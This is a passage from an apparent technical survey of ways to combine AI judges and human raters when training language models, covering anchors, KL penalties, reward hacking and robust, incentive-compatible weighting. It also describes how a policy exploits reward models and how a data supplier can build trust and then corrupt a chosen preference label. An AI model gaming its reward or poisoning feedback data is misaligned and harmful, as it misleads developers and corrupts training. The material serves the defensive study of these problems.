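Afrin and Shihab also tested the rules on real models. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems, and five judges scored them. The researchers fitted and checked the methods on 200 of the problems and compared six ways of combining the scores on the other 120:

| Rule | Problems where it picked a correct answer |
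|---|---|
| Weights from the error covariance, none negative | 13 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for uncertainty | 13 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Best single judge | 9 |

A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer to 44 of the problems, and every rule missed most of those. No rule clearly differed from the plain mean in how many correct answers it picked. However, every alternative except the covariance weights overstated quality more than the mean did, with the best single judge overstating it by 0.104 more.

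Combining judges helped more than choosing how to weight them. The panel of five picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overstated quality less.

The audit covers one task, one small generator and at most 32 answers per problem. Only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, which left few chances for any rule to do better than the others. The plain mean scored just one problem below the three rules ranked above it, so the audit could easily have missed a moderate benefit from weighting. It also tested the rules only by choosing among finished answers, not by training a policy against the judges.

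### Checking the panel with two independent anchors

Noise in a single anchor looks like shared error, and a second anchor with independent errors can remove this effect. Let $e$ be the panel's error on a response, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the errors of two anchors. The panel's measured error is $e - a_1$ against the first anchor and $e - a_2$ against the second. Squaring one measured error adds the anchor's noise to the result. Multiplying the two gives

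$$(e-a_1)(e-a_2) = e^2 - e\,a_1 - e\,a_2 + a_1 a_2$$

If all three errors average zero and are unrelated to one another, the last three terms average zero, leaving the variance of the panel's error. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625 and each anchor's error had a variance of 1, using a single anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, and using the pair gave 0.623.

Independence is hard to obtain. If the judges and both anchors all overrate a long answer by 1 point, both measured errors are zero and the panel looks perfect. Models from different families can still make related errors, and some may be poor measures of quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. A pair that works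 in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separately trained judge, is more credible, but many open-ended tasks have no exact check.

The method also needs a lot of data to give a useful guarantee. In the maths audit, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, for scores from 0 to 1. With 80 pairs of answers for certification, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, about 36 times as large, so the limits were too wide to be useful. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to responses like those in the sample, and further training changes the kind of responses the model gives.

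### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits exploitation without any information about where the errors are. With a penalty constant $\tau$, the best policy for the combined objective gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{1/\tau}$, whether the point reflects quality or error. A larger $\tau$ therefore holds back real improvements as much as hacks. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent a decline, which noticeably lowered performance. With worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rewards, 0.01 was enough and performance hardly suffered.

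Some hacks move the model only slightly from its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives 8% of its answers as lists. Raising this to 50%, without changing anything else, produces a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.61, while picking the best of 12,500 responses allows a divergence of up to 8.4. A limit tight enough to prevent the extra lists would also prevent most useful changes. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that the penalty does not correct errors in the reward model, and that a policy should move away from its starting point where the reward is right.

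Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that tight limits early in training can even make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three values of $\beta$, the constant that controls how closely the policy stays to its reference model. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, and tracked its accuracy on grade-school maths. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy relative to its own:

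| DPO's $\beta$ | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The measurements give little support to the proposed explanation, which is that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, so that later training quickly finds the reward models' blind spots. The policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases. The proof meant to show that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises instead derives that entropy rises with $\beta$.

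The damage figures are fragile too. The measure excludes periods when the reward was behind accuracy, which made up most of the training. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting value close to zero. $\beta$ also set the strength of the drift penalty in the later training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier stage. With only three values of $\beta$, the damage figures would fall in increasing order one time in six by chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs testing with more values and other models.

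## When feedback sources adapt to the weights

Raters, companies that sell preference data and operators of AI judges can exploit reliability weights, as the policy can. They can all work out that agreement with other sources earns weight. The methods for estimating a source's reliability depend on the assumption that its past labels are a fair guide to its next one, but a source that knows how the weights work can break this assumption on purpose.

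### Trust earned on many items and spent on one

Suppose a data supplier wants one comparison to come out wrong. It labels everything else honestly and agrees with the inferred truth on 99 of 100 items. Under the log-odds vote, that record gives it a weight of log 99, or 4.6. Three honest raters, each with an accuracy of 0.8, have a combined weight of 4.2. If the supplier votes against all three on the target comparison, it wins, and the formula gives its answer a 61% chance of being right.

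Winning the vote also protects the supplier's record. The system treats the result of the weighted vote as the truth, so it records the false label as correct and the three honest votes as errors.

A cap on the weight prevents this. If the formula treats every accuracy above 0.9 as 0.9, the supplier's weight is at most 2.2, so the three honest raters outvote the supplier.

The cap lowers accuracy when a source really is excellent. If the supplier is honest and right 99% of the time, the cap changes the outcome only when all three raters disagree with the supplier, which happens on 1.3% of items. The accuracy of the combined vote falls from 99% to 98.7%. If five raters who are each right 70% of the time replace the three, it falls to 96.5%, so a cap reduces accuracy more when the excellent source works alongside weaker ones.

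Shrinkage, which protects against short records, only slows the attack. With the 15 imaginary labels from the earlier example, a record of 99 out of 100 gives a weight of 3.3, and the honest raters win. But after 181 correct labels in a row, the supplier outvotes them again. A cap doesn't stop two suppliers who work together, because if both are at the cap, their combined weight is 4.4, which is enough to win.

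In federated learning, clients such as hospitals train a shared model by sending updates instead of data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns a weight for each client but caps both that weight and the number of clients with nonzero weight. With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, the strictest setting gives exactly six clients a weight of 1/6 each. The caps alone don't ensure that those six are honest. If they included all four malicious clients, those four would hold two thirds of the weight. The method's guarantee therefore also requires an honest majority and a limit on the size of each update.

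Another option is to keep no record, which leaves a source no trust to spend. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider a single yes-or-no question put to equally accurate experts, some of whom know the truth, see everyone's answers and collude. If at most $k$ experts are adversarial and their share is small enough, the best rule under absolute loss is to drop the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest answers and average the rest. The extra loss from an adversarial share $\gamma$ grows in proportion to

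$$\frac{\gamma}{1-2\gamma}$$

This is 0.125 at a share of 10%, 0.33 at 20% and 2 at 40%. In the supplier example, dropping one vote from each end leaves two honest votes. Under this rule, there is no benefit from knowing that some experts are better than others.

### A fixed share of corrupted comparisons

A method's guarantees depend on how much the sources can do. In the simplest setting, an attacker corrupts a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of a finished dataset. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker see all the data before changing both the labels and the recorded behaviour.

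The algorithm fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, the equivalent of least trimmed squares for comparison data. It fits the model, keeps the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons to which the model assigns the highest probability, refits, and repeats. It then trains a policy with a method that tolerates corrupted data. When the data cover less of the problem, it also considers every reward model that fits nearly as well and looks for a policy that does well even under the reward model that scores it lowest.

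The resulting bounds limit how far the policy's reward falls short of a target policy's. The last two columns leave out constants, so only the change from one column to the next is meaningful:

| What the comparisons must cover | Bound | $\varepsilon$ = 1% | $\varepsilon$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which behaviour can differ | $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| The directions that the target policy uses | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
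| The same, plus a stronger condition on the target policy's average features | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The first bound grows as $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Cutting the corruption from 1% to 0.01% shrinks this bound about 41-fold, compared with tenfold for the square-root bound and about threefold for the fourth-root bound. Collecting more data with the same corrupted share doesn't bring any of the bounds to zero.

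Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate the corruption on one topic. If a topic makes up 0.5% of the comparisons, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can rewrite every label on it. The first bound excludes this case by requiring coverage of at least five times $\varepsilon$ in every direction.

The results assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer knows $\varepsilon$. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and did not test language models. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues obtain bounds of order $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for several interacting agents. However, the algorithms that seek a full equilibrium are too slow to run.

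### Sources that drift within a budget

Sources can also change their behaviour during training in response to what has happened so far. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows this but limits how far each source can deviate from an ideal source in total. In each of $T$ rounds, $K$ sources compare the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. For each source, the gaps between its probability of preferring the current policy and the ideal source's probability may add up to at most $\omega$ over all rounds. If the ideal probability is 0.9 and a source reverses it to 0.1, that round adds 0.8 to the source's total.

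Regret here means the shortfall in win rate against the reference policy, compared with the best policy and added up over all rounds. Up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues has a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{T/K} + \omega$$

They also prove that no algorithm can always do better than the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 rounds, 4 sources and a budget of 10, the formula gives 60, an average shortfall of 0.6 percentage points per round. With 100 sources it gives 20, and adding more sources cannot bring it below 10. A source that reverses one comparison in 100 in the way just described needs a budget of 80, which already makes $\omega$ the larger term.

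An example shows why $\omega$ is unavoidable. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference 51% of the time and the other 50%, but every source answers by coin flip. Each source is off by at most 0.01 per round, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. The labels contain no information on which action is better, so any learner picks the worse action half the time on average, for an average regret of 50 over those rounds.

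Treating all labels as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem where plain pooling has regret of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 with the numbers above.

Their algorithm weights each round rather than each source. For each past comparison, it measures how much the plausible reward models disagreed about it, relative to what the earlier data had settled. If this measure $u$ is above 1, the comparison gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{u}$, and otherwise a weight of 1. The lowest weights therefore go to comparisons about which little is known, where false labels can do the most damage. All the sources in a round share the same weight, so no source can build up influence and use it later. The shared weight also prevents the algorithm from benefiting from a source that is better than the others.

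The developer must supply an upper limit for $\omega$, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher. If the algorithm must also learn how the environment responds to actions, the regret gains another term of order $\sqrt{T}$ that adding sources does not reduce.

### Truth revealed after each round

Sometimes the truth arrives late, when a test suite runs, an event happens or users try a product. Weights can then follow accuracy instead of agreement. The multiplicative-weights update starts every source at 1 and, after each round, sets

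$$w \leftarrow w\,(1 - \eta\,\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the source's loss, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a step size. A source's share of the influence is its weight divided by the total.

Regret now means the total loss beyond that of the best single source in hindsight. For a well-chosen $\eta$, it is of order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020, *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*). With $K = 4$ sources and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that is 118, or about 0.012 per round. With 1,000 sources, it is little more than twice as large. The result holds for any sequence of reports and outcomes, so it requires only one good source rather than an honest majority.

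However, the regret guarantee does not protect any particular item. Take the supplier and the three honest raters again, with $\eta = 0.1$ and a loss of 1 for each error. After 99 items, the supplier has made no errors and each rater has made about 20, so the supplier has 73% of the influence. It then lies on item 100. Once the correct answer is known, its share falls to 71%. The supplier is still the best single source, with one error in 100, so the regret guarantee holds even though the lie succeeded.

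### Making honest reports the best way to gain weight

A source may also misreport to gain weight. Whether this works depends partly on the loss. Suppose a rater believes response A is better with probability 0.7. Under absolute loss, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, so the rater does better by exaggerating. Under squared loss, the expected losses are 0.21 and 0.30, and reporting 0.7 gives the lowest expected loss of any report. A loss is called proper if reporting one's true belief always minimizes expected loss, as it does here. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) shows that standard weighted-majority algorithms give experts a reason to misreport under absolute loss but not under squared loss.

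That result assumes that experts care about their raw weight. Freeman and colleagues argue that they care about their share of the total weight, because doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. An expert who cares about share can gain by misreporting, even under squared loss. Suppose three experts start with equal weights and $\eta$ is 0.5. One believes an event has a 50% chance, and the other two report 0%. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so each unit of the first expert's weight makes up a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore does best by reporting about 53.3% instead of 50%. In this example, misreporting raises the expert's expected share only slightly, from 38.55% to 38.57%.

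Their Weighted-Score Update removes the incentive. It updates the share $\pi_i$ directly,

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i\,\bigl[1 - \eta\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\bigr]$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss of all experts, weighted by their shares. The new shares sum to 1 without any division, and each is a linear function of the expert's own loss. Under a proper loss, honesty then gives the highest expected share, and the regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln K}$. On data from a forecasting contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, its regret was almost identical to that of the ordinary multiplicative update.

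Keeping sources honest adds more regret when the learner hears from only one source per round. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) notes that the version of the rule for this case has a worst-case regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, however it is tuned. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

The Weighted-Score Update also assumes that experts look only one round ahead. An expert who plans further might accept a loss now for a larger share later. Freeman and colleagues identified an algorithm that is truthful for such experts, and its average regret shrank in simulations. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) addresses the same case with a proof that assumes independent beliefs.

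*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) applies these ideas to preference training. In each round, raters report the probability that one response is better than another. The developer trains on the weighted average of these reports, releases the model and learns from customers which response was better. Each rater's weight then shrinks in proportion to their mean squared error. Hao and Duan prove that this method's regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$, whereas the regret of a plain average or a median can grow in proportion to $T$.

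Their proof of honesty applies to raters who want to maximize their total raw weight over time. But the training data depend on each rater's share of the total weight, and the weights are updated multiplicatively using squared loss, so the example from Freeman and colleagues applies. The model also leaves out raters who care about a particular comparison. The simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so they don't show how real raters would respond.

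### Raters who care about the trained policy

Many raters would care more about what the model learns than about their own weight. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

Ordinary methods fail this test. Suppose one rater values only brevity and another only detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both raters are honest, A's total value is 1.0 and B's is 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so training picks B. The first rater's value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that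 MaxMin-RLHF can also be manipulated, and that a single strategic rater can make the result of another published method almost arbitrarily bad.

If a method is strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting, then with $K$ raters it achieves at most $1/K$ of the best possible average value in the worst case. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, a rule that follows one of them may leave the other nine with almost no value.

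Their own method settles for approximate protection. It fits a separate linear reward model to each rater, takes the median of each coefficient across raters, and picks a policy that does well under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. It also assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently. With $d$ features, $n$ comparisons per rater and good coverage, a rater can gain at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ by misreporting. The policy falls short of the best average value by at most the order of

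$$\sqrt{d/K} + K\sqrt{d/n}$$

Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. Ignoring constants, the terms are 0.32 and 3.2 with 10 features, 100 raters and 10,000 comparisons per rater. Making them equal would take a million comparisons per rater. These are upper bounds, so the real loss may be much smaller. The first term also relies on the median being close to the mean, which fails when preferences are skewed, such as when 70% of people slightly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the other.

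Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion about the median because they assume raters want something different. If three raters give scores of 3, 5 and 7, the median is 5, and the rater who gave 7 cannot raise it by reporting 10. If that rater wants the result to be near their own view, they may as well be honest, but if they want their own number to be the one used, they should report 5.

The definition of strategyproofness covers a rater who always answers as if they had different preferences. A supplier who is dishonest on only one chosen item fits this description only if some feature distinguishes that item from the rest.

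### Many false identities

Caps and medians count identities, so someone who can open more accounts can get around them. The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed in 2007 for recommender systems, limits the total damage instead. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe how it works:

1. Each new identity starts with a small credit of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of false identities to guard against and $c$ is the total damage to allow.
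2. When an identity rates an item, its rating can move the system's prediction only so far that the possible damage stays within its credit.
3. When the true rating arrives, the credit rises by the amount the identity improved the prediction, or falls by the amount it made it worse.

The damage each identity does can exceed its improvements by at most $c/n$, so the total excess across $n$ identities is at most $c$. With $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, an identity that has made no improvements can do at most 0.001 of damage.

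Under this method, a source that repeats the current prediction leaves it unchanged and gains no credit, so the supplier could not build a reputation on items that the other raters had already settled. It could still gain credit by improving many predictions, then use that credit to distort the prediction for one item. Resnick and Sami accept this because they aim to limit net damage rather than prevent damage on every item.

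This protection makes the system ignore part of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is of order $\log(n/c)$. If each useful rating doubled a rater's credit, a rater would need about ten useful ratings to grow from 0.001 to 1. Guarding against a million identities instead of a thousand would raise that to about twenty. They also prove that any system with the same protection must lose this much in the worst case, because at first an informed rater looks just like a lucky guesser. Since this loss grows with the number of identities, protecting against an unlimited number would require ignoring every rater.

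The limiter counts only the immediate effect of each rating, so it misses any damage a rating does by misleading the system about later items. It must also eventually receive the true rating, and it serves only one user, or one group that receives the same recommendations. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for a whole community that decides whom to deal with. The protocol is guaranteed to limit the worst-case loss for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist.

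### Trust measured by distance from the consensus

When no truth arrives, a tempting substitute is to trust sources that stay close to the consensus. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested this for a network in which independent operators run language models and other participants score the answers from 0 to 10. After each answer, an evaluator's trust changes by

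$$w \leftarrow w\,\bigl[1 + \lambda\,(0.5 - d)\bigr]$$

within fixed limits, where $d$ is the distance between its score and the consensus, divided by 10, and $\lambda$ is a learning rate.

They simulated attacks in which four of the five evaluators were malicious. Three evaluators scored each answer. The table gives the change in the average payment to the models that wrote the answers, compared with no attack, so values nearer zero are better:

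| Attack | Plain mean | Trust-weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| All scores lowered | −52.1% | −52.2% | −57.2% |
| All scores raised | +39.3% | +39.4% | +44.9% |

Trust made almost no difference. Under the formula, an evaluator gains trust whenever its score is less than 5 points from the consensus. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an evaluator that is always 2 points off gains 3% per round, so nearly every evaluator's trust rises to the maximum. Even without attacks, one evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.49 with a measure of answer quality. Its average distance from the consensus was 2.1 points, so it would also tend to gain trust.

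The median did better against scattered errors and worse against coordinated ones. With four malicious evaluators out of five, any three of them include at least two malicious ones, who together control the median. No rule that assumes most evaluators are reliable could have helped there. Without attacks, the median's correlation with answer quality was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the mean.

A stricter threshold would fix part of the problem. The other four evaluators were about 1 point from the consensus on average, so replacing 0.5 with 0.15 would have lowered the misaligned evaluator's trust and raised theirs. But it would do little to stop an evaluator from using its accumulated trust to manipulate one item. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a score 10 points from the consensus would then lower trust by 8.5%, and the evaluator could regain that with nine scores within half a point. The manipulated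 score also doesn't have to be extreme, since moderate outliers can shift a robust estimate more than extreme ones.

Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional anchor tasks, which have verified answers. A source cannot change these answers by voting on them, but if it can recognise the anchors, it can answer them honestly and lie elsewhere. Even when anchors are hidden, they are more likely to catch a source that lies often than one that lies once. If 5% of items are anchors, a source that lies on 100 random items has a 0.6% chance of avoiding every anchor, while a source that lies once has a 95% chance.
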